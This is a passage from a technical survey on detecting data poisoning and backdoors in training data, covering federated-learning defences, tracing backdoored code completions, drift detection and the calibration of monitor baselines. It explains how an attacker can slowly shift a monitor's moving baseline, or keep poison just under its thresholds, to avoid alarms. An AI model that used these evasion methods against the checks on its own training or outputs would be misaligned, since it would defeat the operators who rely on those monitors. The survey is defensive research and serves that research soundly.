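| DFL-Dual (clustering) | 5.5% | 45.6% | 93.4% | 91.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 11.0% | 11.5% | 94.3% | 94.1% |
| FLAME | 10.6% | 6.4% | 93.2% | 93.0% |
| UBAR (distance and loss tests) | 5.3% | 7.3% | 92.9% | 79.5% |

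Bouchiha and colleagues say the first three defences failed because they rely on honest updates being similar. UBAR blocked the attack, but at least one honest client ended up with a much worse model. In another test, on smartphone sensor data, UBAR's lowest accuracy fell to 76%, which they attribute to its high false-positive rate. Uneven data doesn't explain every failure, because on CIFAR-10 the strongest attack succeeded at least 67% of the time against all 13 defences even when the clients' data was alike.

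Trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, performed well in the table but not in *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025). In that paper's FashionMNIST tests, the model's accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% as the data became more uneven (from α = 0.5 to α = 0.1). The paper attributes this to honest updates spreading out, which makes a malicious update harder to distinguish from them. Some of the drop may also come from the uneven data itself.

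*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) is a counterexample. It summarises each update with a few statistics, such as its norm, the share of the norm in each layer and the number of near-zero entries, and flags clients far from the median summary. Precision stayed at about 0.80 even at α = 0.1, so roughly one flagged client in five was honest. If the filter catches every malicious client, that precision corresponds to a false-positive rate of 6.25% when 20% of clients are malicious and 17% when 40% are. The test used handwritten digits and attackers who reversed the signs of their updates, so it provides little evidence about subtle backdoors.

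Methods designed to treat clients fairly can make honest updates look even more suspicious. In q-fair federated learning, a client multiplies its update by Fᵢ^q, where Fᵢ is its loss, so that the shared model improves most for clients on which it performs badly. With q = 1, an honest client with a loss of 2 and an original update of norm 0.5 sends an update of norm 1. A malicious client with the same original norm and a loss of 0.5 would normally send an update of norm 0.25, but it can multiply that update by four, so the server can't tell from the norm which client is honest.

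*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of each update's direction. The server uses 20 trusted examples per class to compute the update that each class would produce, then checks whether a client's update is a plausible mixture of these class updates. In tests with ten honest clients and four attackers per round, at α = 1, the method rejected 0% to 9.7% of the honest updates from high-loss clients. But after removing unusually large updates, it rejects those that fit the mixture worst until it reaches its limit of four rejections per round. With ten honest clients and no attackers, the rule as described would reject four honest updates.

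Separate baselines are also possible here. *Poison to Detect* (2025), which studies how clients can detect a malicious server, suggests that each client divide its scores by their recent variance. Clients with similar data could also set a threshold together. This would prevent a client from looking suspicious just because its data always produces variable scores. However, a malicious participant could widen its own limits by sending variable scores.

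### What deletion costs rare groups

When false alarms fall repeatedly on the same group of clients, the model may lose most of what it could learn from that group. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) argues that precision matters less in practice when most clients are honest, presumably because plenty of honest clients remain. This is reasonable if false alarms fall on clients at random.

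In the two-source example, deleting everything above the pooled threshold of 2.57 reduces the small source from 5% of the data to 1%. The documents left from the small source are also unrepresentative of it, because they have the smallest gradients and so are mostly ones the model already predicts well.

Repeating the process removes nearly all of the small source. After the first deletion, the pooled mean is 1.01 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the new threshold is 1.73. Of the small source's original 500,000 documents, about 98,000 survive the first round and fewer than 3,000 survive the second. The large source loses almost nothing. This calculation assumes that the gradient norms stay the same. If the developer retrains the model between rounds, the new model will have seen less of the small source, and its gradients on that source may grow.

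In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured which institutions lose influence, using three medical datasets, each divided among four or six hospitals or regions as in reality. Several robust rules, including the median and trimmed mean, gave the least influence to whichever institution's updates were most unusual. For heart disease, this was the smallest participant, a Swiss hospital with 30 of the 486 training patients. For breast cancer and skin lesions, larger institutions tended to lose influence instead, so the group that a filter treats as an outlier isn't necessarily small.

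Weighting each hospital by its number of patients can let one hospital determine the result. In the skin-lesion data, one centre has 53.4% of the training images, so a weighted median equals that centre's value for every parameter. The other five centres have no influence on the result, and the defence fails if the attacker controls the largest one.

Malkani also trained the same model without the attacking institution and without an attack, to separate the damage done by the attack from the effect of losing that institution's honest data. For the largest skin-lesion centre, losing the honest data reduced accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points under the rules that count each hospital equally. The centre's malicious updates reduced it by only another 2.3 to 3.8 points. For the largest heart-disease hospital, losing the honest data reduced accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 points. Wrongly excluding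 a large honest hospital could therefore do more harm than admitting an attacker under one of these rules.

Average accuracy can understate the harm to people in the excluded group. If a group makes up 5% of the test data and its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, overall accuracy drops by only 1.5 points. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that existing approaches may undervalue or exclude clients with rare data, and that incentive schemes can punish honest clients for being different. Developers should therefore compare each group's accuracy before and after removing flagged data, and can set that data aside in case a rare group turns out to need it.

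### Testing on clean data that resembles the poison

A detector can have a low false-positive rate on randomly chosen clean data but a high one on the clean data most easily mistaken for poisoned data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, July 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool that illustrates the difference. CodeTracer starts from malicious code that a model has already produced and looks for the training files responsible. A language model summarises the unsafe behaviour. An encoder, which turns code into vectors, then retrieves the 500 training files most similar to the malicious code, and the language model judges whether each one behaves in the same way.

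The researchers tested CodeTracer with 80,000 clean Python files, sampled at random, and 20 poisoned files for most attacks. It missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. The paper rounds the false-positive rate to 0.00, but the tool flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test, or 0.03% to 0.09%. With 20 poisoned files, precision was only about 22% to 44%.

The design also caps the false-positive rate. Only 500 files reach the final judgement, so if 20 of them are poisoned, CodeTracer can flag at most 480 clean files, or 0.6% of the 80,000. The other 79,520 count as correct decisions although the language model never examined them. Among the clean files the model did examine, the false-positive rate was 5% to 15%. That rate better reflects how the tool handles clean code that resembles the poison.

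Even these 480 files may not be a difficult test, because random sampling doesn't guarantee many close matches. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that the three unsafe patterns in the experiments are common in ordinary code. One turns off the check of a website's security certificate, which programmers often do while testing their own servers. Help Net Security argues that a low false-positive rate is meaningful only if the clean test files include code like this.

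Some of these false alarms may be useful. If an honest programmer turned off certificate checks in a file, the file can still teach a model to write insecure code, so the model's developer might want to delete it anyway. But the alarm isn't evidence of an attack, and a file that uses the same functions safely should stay in the dataset.

A matched test needs different clean examples for each kind of monitor. For a monitor that flags fixed responses, it needs licences, quotations and standard disclaimers. For one that flags large gradients, it needs rare languages, accidental label errors and repetitive documents. In federated training, it needs honest clients with unusual data. The test should report a separate false-positive rate for each group, because a monitor can flag every example in a small group and still have a low overall rate. If 100 of 80,000 clean files closely resemble the poison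 and the monitor flags all 100 but no other clean files, its overall false-positive rate is only 0.125%.

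## Drift in streaming data

Many models keep learning after release. For example, a fraud detector may train on each day's transactions, and a recommendation system on each hour's clicks. Their normal gradient norm and entropy shift over time because both the incoming data and the model itself change.

Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on typical data in January and 0.99 in March. The typical last-layer gradient norm falls from 0.14 to 0.014, and the output entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.056. A monitor that still uses January's baseline in March won't flag a norm of 0.14, although that is now ten times the typical value. If customers then start buying in a way the model hasn't seen, the norms of clean examples rise again and the monitor raises false alarms.

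An operator can tell whether the model or the data has changed by storing some examples and rescoring them with each new version of the model. If the stored examples' scores change, the model has changed. If they stay the same while scores on incoming data rise, the data has changed. Storing the whole stream is usually impractical (*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, 2026), so the operator has to choose which examples to keep.

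### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, define the main types of drift by how the new data replaces the old. In sudden drift, every example after a certain moment comes from the new distribution, as when a sensor breaks. In gradual drift, old and new examples arrive mixed together between times t₁ and t₂, and the chance that an example at time t is new rises steadily:

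α = (t − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

In gradual drift, new data steadily replaces old data, so about one example in five is new twenty days into a 100-day transition. In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns, as holiday shopping does every December. Korycki and Krawczyk also distinguish incremental drift, in which the data passes through intermediate stages, as when a sensor slowly loses its calibration.

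In gradual drift, a growing share of the data comes from a new source. If the old data has an average score of 1.0 and the new data 2.0, the mean is 1.2 when 20% of the data is new, with separate peaks at 1.0 and 2.0. Incremental drift, where all the data changes slowly, could give the same mean with a single peak at 1.2. A monitor that records only the mean can't distinguish the two. An attacker who sends a growing share of poison also produces two peaks, so the shape of the distribution doesn't show whether the cause is gradual drift or poisoning.

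Researchers also distinguish real drift, in which the correct label for a given input changes, from virtual drift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Poisoning looks like real drift when it flips labels, and can look like virtual drift when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled.

### Frozen and moving baselines

A frozen baseline stays as the operator first recorded it. A sliding window uses only recent scores, such as those from the past 14 days. An exponentially weighted average adjusts the old baseline B a little with each new value x:

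new B = (1 − λ) × old B + λx

A larger λ makes the baseline follow new data faster.

Suppose a monitor records the average gradient norm each day. The daily values have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the monitor raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations, or 0.3, above the baseline. The mean then rises by 0.05 a day. The table ignores random variation.

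| Baseline | Eventual gap between new value and baseline | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Keeps growing | Day 7 |
| Previous day | 0.05 | Never |
| Mean of past 7 days | 0.20 | Never |
| Mean of past 14 days | 0.375 | Day 9 |
| Weighted average, λ = 0.2 | 0.25 | Never |
| Weighted average, λ = 0.1 | 0.50 | Day 9 |

The frozen baseline raises an alarm after a week whether the cause is an attacker or a slow change in customers' habits. If the change is harmless and permanent, the alarm repeats every day until somebody replaces the baseline. If the baseline is instead updated daily to the previous day's value, the trend never raises an alarm, even though the mean rises by 1.5, or 15 of the original standard deviations, over 30 days. Even CUSUM would accumulate nothing against the updated baseline, because the daily rise of half a standard deviation is no larger than its usual allowance.

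Longer memory helps detect drift, but only above a certain speed. If the daily mean rises steadily by s per day, the gap between it and its weighted average settles at s/λ. With λ = 0.1 and an alarm threshold of 0.3, an attacker can raise the mean by up to 0.03 a day indefinitely without triggering an alarm.

The results in the table also depend on the monitor keeping the original standard deviation of 0.1. If the monitor recalculates it from the 14-day window, the rising values in the window eventually increase it to 0.225. The alarm then requires a gap of 0.675, which the 14-day window never produces.

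An operator can run a frozen and a moving baseline together. The moving baseline detects sudden changes without repeatedly flagging older ones, and the frozen baseline shows how far the data has drifted in total. If drift recurs, each phase needs its own baseline. For example, if gradient norms rise every weekend, a baseline taken from the previous day could raise a false alarm every Saturday, while separate weekday and weekend baselines would not.

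### Poisoning the baseline slowly

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies attackers who exploit the regular retraining of software that detects unusual traffic in large computer networks. Operators retrain this software, often weekly, because normal traffic changes. It applies principal component analysis to normal traffic and flags measurements with too large a component outside the few main directions of variation.

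An attacker who plans to flood part of a network can first add small, slowly increasing amounts of traffic there. With each retraining, the detector treats more of this variation as normal, so less of the later flood falls outside the directions it has learned as normal. Rubinstein and colleagues call this method "Boiling Frog". It could raise the share of missed attacks as much as faster poisoning did, using far less extra traffic but taking longer.

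Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, chooses directions by the more robust median absolute deviation instead of the variance. It sets the threshold from a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails than a normal curve. For errors with a standard deviation of 1, a one-sided false-positive rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 3.09 under a normal curve and 4.39 under a Laplace distribution.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested both detectors on traffic from Abilene, a US research network. Moderate poisoning brought the original detector close to random guessing but had little effect on the robust one. Without poisoning, the two detectors' error rates on this network differed only slightly.

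How far an attacker can move a baseline depends on how much of the data the attacker supplies. Suppose clean scores average 1.0, the baseline is the mean of all recent scores, and every poisoned score sits 0.3 above the baseline, just low enough to pass. If a share a of the data is poisoned, the baseline B settles where

B = (1 − a) × 1.0 + a × (B + 0.3)

which gives B = 1 + 0.3a/(1 − a). An attacker with 5% of the data can raise the baseline by only 0.016, however long the attack lasts. With 75% of the data, the rise is 0.9. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives limits of this kind for detectors that measure distance from a moving average, and finds that suitable constraints on the attacker can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult.

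Separate baselines for different sources reduce false alarms on varied data, but an attacker who controls most of a small source can shift that source's baseline a long way.

Some detectors fail even when the poisoning isn't gradual. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added attack records to the supposedly normal training data of 11 detectors for a water-treatment plant. With random attack records equal to 1% of the clean data, the F1 score of a detector based on nearest neighbours fell from 0.848 to 0.335. The score of a detector based on principal component analysis fell by at most 0.045 in any test, even with attack records equal to 10% of the clean data.

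That result is consistent with the earlier findings about principal component analysis, because Ozbek and colleagues inserted existing attack records, whereas Rubinstein and colleagues designed traffic to exploit the method's reliance on variance. Ozbek and colleagues also set every threshold on clean, labelled data, which they acknowledge may be optimistic.

### Detecting adversarial drift

Korycki and Krawczyk argue that ordinary drift detectors measure whether data has changed but can't distinguish poisoning from genuine change. They use the term "adversarial drift" for drift that an attacker creates. In one form, the attacker corrupts scattered examples, which can slow or distort the model's adaptation to a real change. In the other, the poisoned examples form a consistent false pattern, which can set off a false drift alarm and make the model adapt to the attacker's data.

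The detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reproduce examples, including their labels. Its errors grow when the data changes. The method averages these errors over batches of 25 to 100 examples and tracks the trend. It tests whether the trend up to one batch helps predict the trend at the next, and signals drift if it doesn't.

Because the detector keeps learning, poisoned data could also change what it treats as normal. Two additions are meant to prevent this. One limits the influence of extreme examples on each update, and the other switches off inputs that a built-in noise model identifies as corrupted.

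Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million examples. Six were artificial, with known types of drift, and six came from applications such as particle physics, protein structure and network intrusion. The researchers added the poison themselves, either by changing the labels of 5% to 25% of examples or by inserting 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 examples each. They paired the new detector and each of five existing ones with the same kind of classifier and measured the classifier's performance.

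The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams under both kinds of attack. Its average robustness score was 0.82 with changed labels, compared with 0.66 for the existing detector with the best average rank. With false patterns, the scores were 0.75 and 0.46. It also ranked first when only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels. Without the noise model and the limit on extreme examples, it did only slightly better than existing detectors. The noise model helped more against false patterns, and the limit helped more against changed labels.

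The paper defines the score as the share of performance the classifier loses under attack, so lower should be better, but its tables rank higher values as better. The tables probably show the share of performance kept, which would fit the accuracy results the paper describes.

Korycki and Krawczyk also don't report how often the detector raised false alarms or mistook genuine drift for an attack. They assume that genuine drift becomes more common as the stream continues, while poison arrives periodically and makes up a small part of the data. That assumption could fail if a brief sale or a news event produced a short, consistent pattern that is harmless, or if an attacker poisoned the stream continuously.

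### False alarms in recent tests

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, measured the time between drift detectors' false alarms on an artificial stream with gradual drift. One detector, ADWIN, compares the averages of older and newer parts of a window, while another, DDM, checks for a rise in the model's error rate. The table shows the average number of examples between false alarms for ADWIN, DDM and CUSUM, each monitoring the errors of three simple learning models.

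| Model being monitored | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 9,728 | 91,195 | 238,456 |
| Hoeffding tree | 6,846 | 70,801 | 1,408 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 4,365 | 28,891 | 23,130 |

The choice of model can change the number of false alarms more than a hundredfold, even with the same stream and detector. On a stream of one million examples a day, DDM would raise about 710 false alarms a day with a Hoeffding tree and about 4 with naive Bayes, but with naive Bayes it also missed 70% of the drifts.

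In a larger comparison of ten detectors on 16 datasets, Iovine and colleagues found that detectors generally did worse on gradual than on sudden drift. No detector was best on every measure. All ten used default settings, so tuning might have improved some results.

In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested drift detectors on 40 streams of 20,000 examples each, ten of which had no drift. ADWIN raised false alarms in 18% of runs, DDM in 65%, and EDDM, a variant of DDM, in every run. The Page-Hinkley test, another error-based method, raised them in 13%. Oda found no settings for DDM or EDDM that prevented false alarms on streams without drift. Page-Hinkley avoided them only with a threshold that missed every drift in one of the tests.

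Oda's own detector trains two classifiers to tell old data from new. One receives only the inputs, and the other also receives the labels. If the labels help, the relationship between inputs and labels has changed, which indicates real drift. If the inputs alone are enough to tell them apart, the drift is virtual. The detector raised no false alarms in 40 runs and identified the type of drift correctly each time, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. Its slowest detection took 1,650 examples.

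Sampling noise can also cause false alarms when a monitor compares small batches with a fixed baseline. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew daily batches from the same census data as the baseline, so there was no drift. The population stability index, which compares the shares of examples in ten ranges of values, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200, and on no days with batches of 300. Singh also writes that a correction for multiple tests reduced false alarms for other detectors, but the paper's detailed tables show the same counts with and without it.

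Continually updating a detector doesn't eliminate false alarms from drift. *METANOIA* (2025), an intrusion detection system, combines continual learning with rules designed to keep it from learning malicious behaviour. Without *METANOIA*'s added components, continual learning averaged 340 false positives, with a precision of 0.018.

In the three drift evaluations, the data contained no poison, and an alarm was false only when no drift had occurred. If the same detectors were used to monitor for poison, alarms raised by harmless drift would also be false, so the false-alarm rate on the same streams would be higher whenever a detector correctly detected drift.

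### Finding the cause of an alarm

Suppose poison causes 1% of drift alarms. A clue that is ten times as likely under poisoning as under harmless drift raises the probability of poison to 9%. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to 50%. An operator therefore usually needs several kinds of evidence before blaming an attacker.

The source and arrival time of unusual data are often the easiest things to check. If most of a rise in gradient norms comes from a few accounts created last week, poisoning becomes more plausible. But a new customer or a software update can also produce a burst of unusual data from one source. An attacker can avoid this pattern by using old accounts and spreading the poison over months, and source records don't help if the attacker can falsify them.

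Independent sources can confirm a change in the outside world. If a new kind of payment appears at five unrelated banks, an attacker who controls data from one bank probably didn't cause it. Rubinstein and colleagues make a similar point about network routers, where false traffic reports from one site could conflict with its neighbours' reports. This check fails when a genuine change is local, such as a new scanner at one hospital. It also fails when apparently separate sources copy the same material, or when the attacker can publish in all of them.

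A fixed, trusted test set shows whether training on new data has made the model worse on known examples. A large fall in accuracy after one update is a reason to examine that update. However, genuine drift may make the old labels wrong, so a model that adapts correctly can score worse. Like other accuracy tests, this one can also miss backdoors and targeted poisoning. On 2,000 test examples, one changed prediction moves accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, while chance variation at 95% accuracy is about 0.5 points.

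Delayed labels can provide stronger evidence. A bank may learn weeks later which payments were fraudulent, and can then check whether the examples that caused the alarm had correct labels. These labels are useful only if the attacker can't influence them, and they won't expose poisoned examples whose labels were correct from the start. Waiting for labels also delays detection. When Oda withheld labels for 1,000 or 2,000 examples, detection of real drift came exactly that many examples later. In the earlier example with a rise of 0.05 a day, the mean would move ten standard deviations during a 20-day wait.

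An operator could stop the model from learning while waiting for this evidence, but how much accuracy this would lose depends on the type of drift. In one of Oda's tests, the rule that determined the labels changed, and a model that never retrained was 60.4% accurate, compared with 86.2% for one that did. When only the mix of inputs changed, the figures were 89.4% and 89.6%.

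## What the baseline data must be

In the 10-million-document example, half of the alarms are real if the monitor's false-positive rate is 0.0024%. To hold that rate, the monitor needs a baseline of about 42,000 scores. The baseline must be free of poison, cover every kind of data the monitor will score, come from the same model under the same training conditions, and be up to date.

### Size

A conformal p-value compares a new score directly with the n clean scores in the baseline:

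p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 clean gradient norms are at least as large as a new one, p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm when p is no larger than the target false-positive rate. As with an empirical quantile, the scores can follow any distribution, as long as the scores of new clean items follow the same one (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*).

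With n clean scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which a new score gets when it is more extreme than all of them. A p-value of 0.0024% therefore requires about 42,000 clean scores. With 10,000, the p-value can't fall below about 0.01%, so a monitor with a target of 0.0024% would never raise an alarm, however extreme the score.

The monitor meets its target only on average over all the baselines the operator might have collected. A baseline that happens to contain few extreme clean scores gives a threshold that is too strict, and the operator then gets too many false alarms for as long as that baseline is in use. If the threshold is the ℓ-th most extreme clean score, the true false-positive rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, and its standard deviation is about 1/√ℓ of the target. For a target of 0.0024%, this gives:

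| Clean scores | Threshold | Relative spread | Rate that one baseline in 20 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42,000 | Most extreme score | 100% | 0.0072% |
| 417,000 | 10th most extreme | 32% | 0.0038% |
| 4.17 million | 100th most extreme | 10% | 0.0028% |

In the unlucky case with 42,000 scores, the monitor would flag about 720 clean documents instead of 240, and its precision would be 25% instead of 50%. The false-alarm rate can also miss easier targets. Bates and colleagues point out that with 1,600 clean scores and a target of 1%, the true rate can exceed 1.5%. Under the Beta distribution, the chance of this is about 3%.

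An operator can also test a finished monitor on fresh clean items. If it raises no alarms on n items, the true false-positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate of 0.0024% this way takes 125,000 clean items, in addition to those used to set the threshold. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter p-value that is valid at every threshold at once for a chosen share of baselines, such as 90%. With 1,000 clean scores, this raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. Reaching 0.0024% would then require about 192,000 clean scores.

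A defender can choose what share q of the alarms may be false, instead of choosing a false-positive rate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m items, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and flags the k items with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values, the expected share of alarms that are false is then at most q, again on average over baselines. For q = 50% and 10 million documents, flagging 475 of them means a p-value cut-off of 475 × 0.5/10,000,000 = 0.0024%, the same figure as before. With only 10,000 clean scores, about 1,240 documents would tie for the smallest p-value, but the procedure would need at least 2,000 to flag any of them, so it would usually flag nothing.

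The shared baseline is a bigger problem when a defender combines many p-values into one test of whether a dataset contains any poison. Fisher's method does this by adding up their logarithms, but it assumes the p-values are independent, and p-values that share a baseline are not. Bates and colleagues show that for large samples with three new items per clean score, a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of baselines, it gives one at least 71.7% of the time.

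A baseline is probably too small if the threshold is its single most extreme score, or if two random halves of it give clearly different thresholds.

### Purity

If the threshold is the most extreme of 42,000 baseline scores, one poisoned document can ruin it. Suppose the defender draws the baseline at random from the 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. The sample will contain 1.04 poisoned documents on average, with a 65% chance of at least one. A larger random sample doesn't help, because the expected number of poisoned documents grows in proportion to the sample size.

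*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how contamination of a small trusted dataset affects five defences that rely on it. Two of them, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, remove backdoors from a trained model.

| Defence | Poison in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with the contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector (finds poisoned images) | 1 of 100 | 99.95% of poison found | 3.11% |
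| MNTD (finds backdoored models) | 10 of 1,000 | AUC 0.999 | 0.628 |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MW-Net (trains despite wrong labels) | 20 of 100 | Accuracy 91.2% | 81.8% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that less than 1% poison is enough to badly weaken these defences. That is true of I-BAU, and the first two defences failed at exactly 1%, but Neural Cleanse was tested with 3% and MW-Net with 20%. The table reports only one level of contamination for each defence, so it doesn't show where the decline begins.

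All five use the trusted data for more than setting a threshold. The same is true of the 11 detectors for a water-treatment plant that Ozbek and colleagues trained on contaminated data. Three of the four with the highest F1 scores on clean data fell sharply when random attack records equal to 1% of the clean data were added to the training pool. A neural network that reconstructs sequences fell from 0.881 to 0.440, a detector based on local density from 0.876 to 0.398, and one based on angles between points from 0.874 to 0.305. Detectors that compare a new record with its neighbours are vulnerable because the attack records become neighbours themselves. The F1 score of an isolation forest, which measures how few random splits it takes to separate a record from the rest, did not fall in any test. But with clean training data it scored only 0.733 and missed 42% of attacks.

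Human inspection doesn't guarantee purity either. Zeng and colleagues made 16 versions of a set of 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, each with 10% poison from a different attack, and had three professional labellers inspect each version. The labellers missed about one poisoned image in ten when the attack changed both pixels and labels, but more than 86% when it changed only pixels. They also rejected 9.13% of the clean images, so their detection of pixel-only attacks was close to guessing. Inspection would therefore reduce the contamination from 10% to about 1.3% for attacks that also change labels, but only to about 9.5% for pixel-only attacks. The photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels, and people may do better with larger ones.

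Zeng and colleagues' META-SIFT extracts a clean subset from a contaminated dataset. A model trained on clean data should have a high loss on poisoned data, so the method searches for the split of the dataset that maximizes this loss. There are too many splits to try them all, so META-SIFT trains a small network to give each example a weight between 0 and 1 based on its loss. It averages the weights over several runs on randomly altered copies of the images, then selects the examples with the highest weights in each class.

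The 1,000 images it selected from CIFAR-10 contained no poison under any of 12 attacks. Simpler methods often did worse than random selection. One treated examples with a high loss early in training as clean, because backdoored examples tend to have a low one. But wrongly labelled images have a high loss at first, so under a label-flipping attack, 69% of the images this method selected from the attacked class were clean, compared with 83.3% for random selection.

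META-SIFT still limits the size of the baseline, however. On a dataset of 39,209 traffic-sign images, its selections for attacks that change only pixels were reliable up to about 2,000 images. That is more than enough for the defences in the table, but 2,000 clean scores can't give a p-value below about 0.05%.

If the threshold falls sharply when the operator leaves out a single source, that source may be contaminated. It could also just be unusual, so somebody still has to look at its most extreme items.

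### Coverage

These numbers apply separately to each source, language or class whose clean scores differ from the rest. In the two-source example, a pooled threshold flagged 80% of the clean documents from the small source. With 20 groups and a target false-alarm rate of 0.0024% in each, the defender needs 20 × 42,000 = 840,000 clean scores, plus 2.5 million fresh clean items to confirm the rates.

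Rare groups cause most of the difficulty. If a language makes up 0.1% of the 10 million documents, the dataset contains only 10,000 documents in that language, so checking all of them cannot yield 42,000 clean ones. The defender has to find more text in the language elsewhere or accept a higher false-positive rate for it.

Accepting a higher false-positive rate in small groups greatly reduces the number of clean scores needed. Suppose there is one large group and 19 small ones of 10,000 documents each. With a target rate of 0.1% in the small groups, each needs only about 1,000 clean scores, and the total for all 20 groups falls from 840,000 to 61,000. The monitor then flags about 190 clean documents in the small groups and 235 in the large one. If it still flags 238 poisoned documents, precision falls from 50% to 36%. A clean document in a small group is also 42 times as likely to be flagged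 as one in the large group, so developers shouldn't delete flagged documents automatically.

Even a tiny trusted set causes fewer false alarms when it covers the classes evenly. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) detects poisoned images by comparing them with a few verified clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified images were spread evenly over the ten classes, and 1,500 to 2,200 when they were chosen at random. The paper's main results imply about 270 to 505 wrongful removals for the balanced set, which is still far fewer than for the random one. If a defender picks 20 images at random from ten equally common classes, an average of 1.2 classes get none.

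Methods for making a baseline purer can make its coverage worse. META-SIFT tends to select examples that fit well with the rest of the data, so it probably leaves out many rare but clean ones. A threshold based on its selection would then be too strict for these rare examples, which already cause the most false alarms.

When the baseline covers a group of documents poorly, that group usually gets far more than its share of alarms. If a language makes up 1% of the data but half of the flagged documents, either the baseline contains too little of it or an attacker has targeted it. Scoring documents in that language that have been verified separately can show which.

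### Match

A monitor should compute its baseline scores with the same model, at the same stage of training, as the scores it is checking. If the model hasn't trained on the data being checked, it shouldn't have trained on the baseline data either. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on clean examples from its training data and 0.9 on new ones. With two classes, the gradient norms of new clean data would be ten times those in a baseline of old training examples. Bates and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using one part of the clean data to build the score and the other to calibrate it.

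For a monitor of batch gradients, the batch size also has to match. If g is the average gradient over the clean data and V is the total variance of individual gradients around it, the mean squared norm of the gradient for a random batch of B examples is

‖g‖² + V/B

With ‖g‖ = 0.3 and V = 256, the typical norm is √(0.09 + 0.25) = 0.58 for batches of 1,024 and √(0.09 + 1) = 1.04 for batches of 256. Reducing the batch size, for example when moving the run to fewer GPUs, could therefore set off an alarm at almost every step even if the data hasn't changed.

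The learning rate, the factor by which training multiplies each gradient before changing the parameters, affects the baseline less directly. Two runs with different learning-rate schedules will have learned different amounts by step 10,000, so a baseline recorded at that step in one run may not fit the other. In federated training, the learning rate also scales each client's update. For a single step of plain gradient descent, doubling the learning rate doubles the update's norm.

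The best check for a mismatch is to score clean items that weren't used to set the threshold. If the baseline fits, their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Out of 1,000 such items, about 10 should have a p-value of 0.01 or less, though the count will usually vary between 4 and 16. If 50 do, the monitor is scoring too many clean items as abnormal. If none do, the baseline is too permissive and the monitor may be missing poison.

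### Currency

When only the model has changed, the operator can keep the trusted items and score them again. *GradSentry* reports a speed of 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, at which rescoring 42,000 items takes 14 to 35 minutes. Rescoring is reasonable for every new model version and after any change to the training settings.

When the data has changed, the operator needs new trusted items, which gives an attacker a chance to poison the baseline. If recent data is added automatically, slow poisoning can gradually shift the baseline, so passing the monitor shouldn't be enough for an item to be added. New items need a separate check whenever the developer adds a source or language, or when the p-values of fresh clean items are no longer evenly spread.

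The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, calls for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model. It also recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and that organisations keep a signed, append-only record of changes. This makes it hard for any one party to alter the data undetected.

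The guidance covers datasets in general, but the same rules would suit a baseline. Whoever proposes new baseline items shouldn't approve them, and a data supplier shouldn't approve its own data. Before signing, the reviewer can apply the new threshold to items that the old one flagged. If many would now pass, the reviewer should find out why. Keeping the old baseline lets the operator go back to it if the new one turns out to contain poisoned data.

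### Ways to obtain trusted data

The most direct method is to check items by hand. At one minute per document, checking 42,000 documents would take 700 hours, and checking 840,000 would take 14,000 hours. Inspectors could still miss subtle poison. *SAGE* needs much less checking because it also learns from poisoned examples. By default, its verified set for CIFAR-10 contains two clean images from each class and two poisoned ones.

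*SAGE* first trains a network on a separate dataset to give images of the same class similar features. For each image in the suspect dataset, it then computes

ĝ = Σ exp(τsⱼ)gⱼ / Σ exp(τsⱼ)

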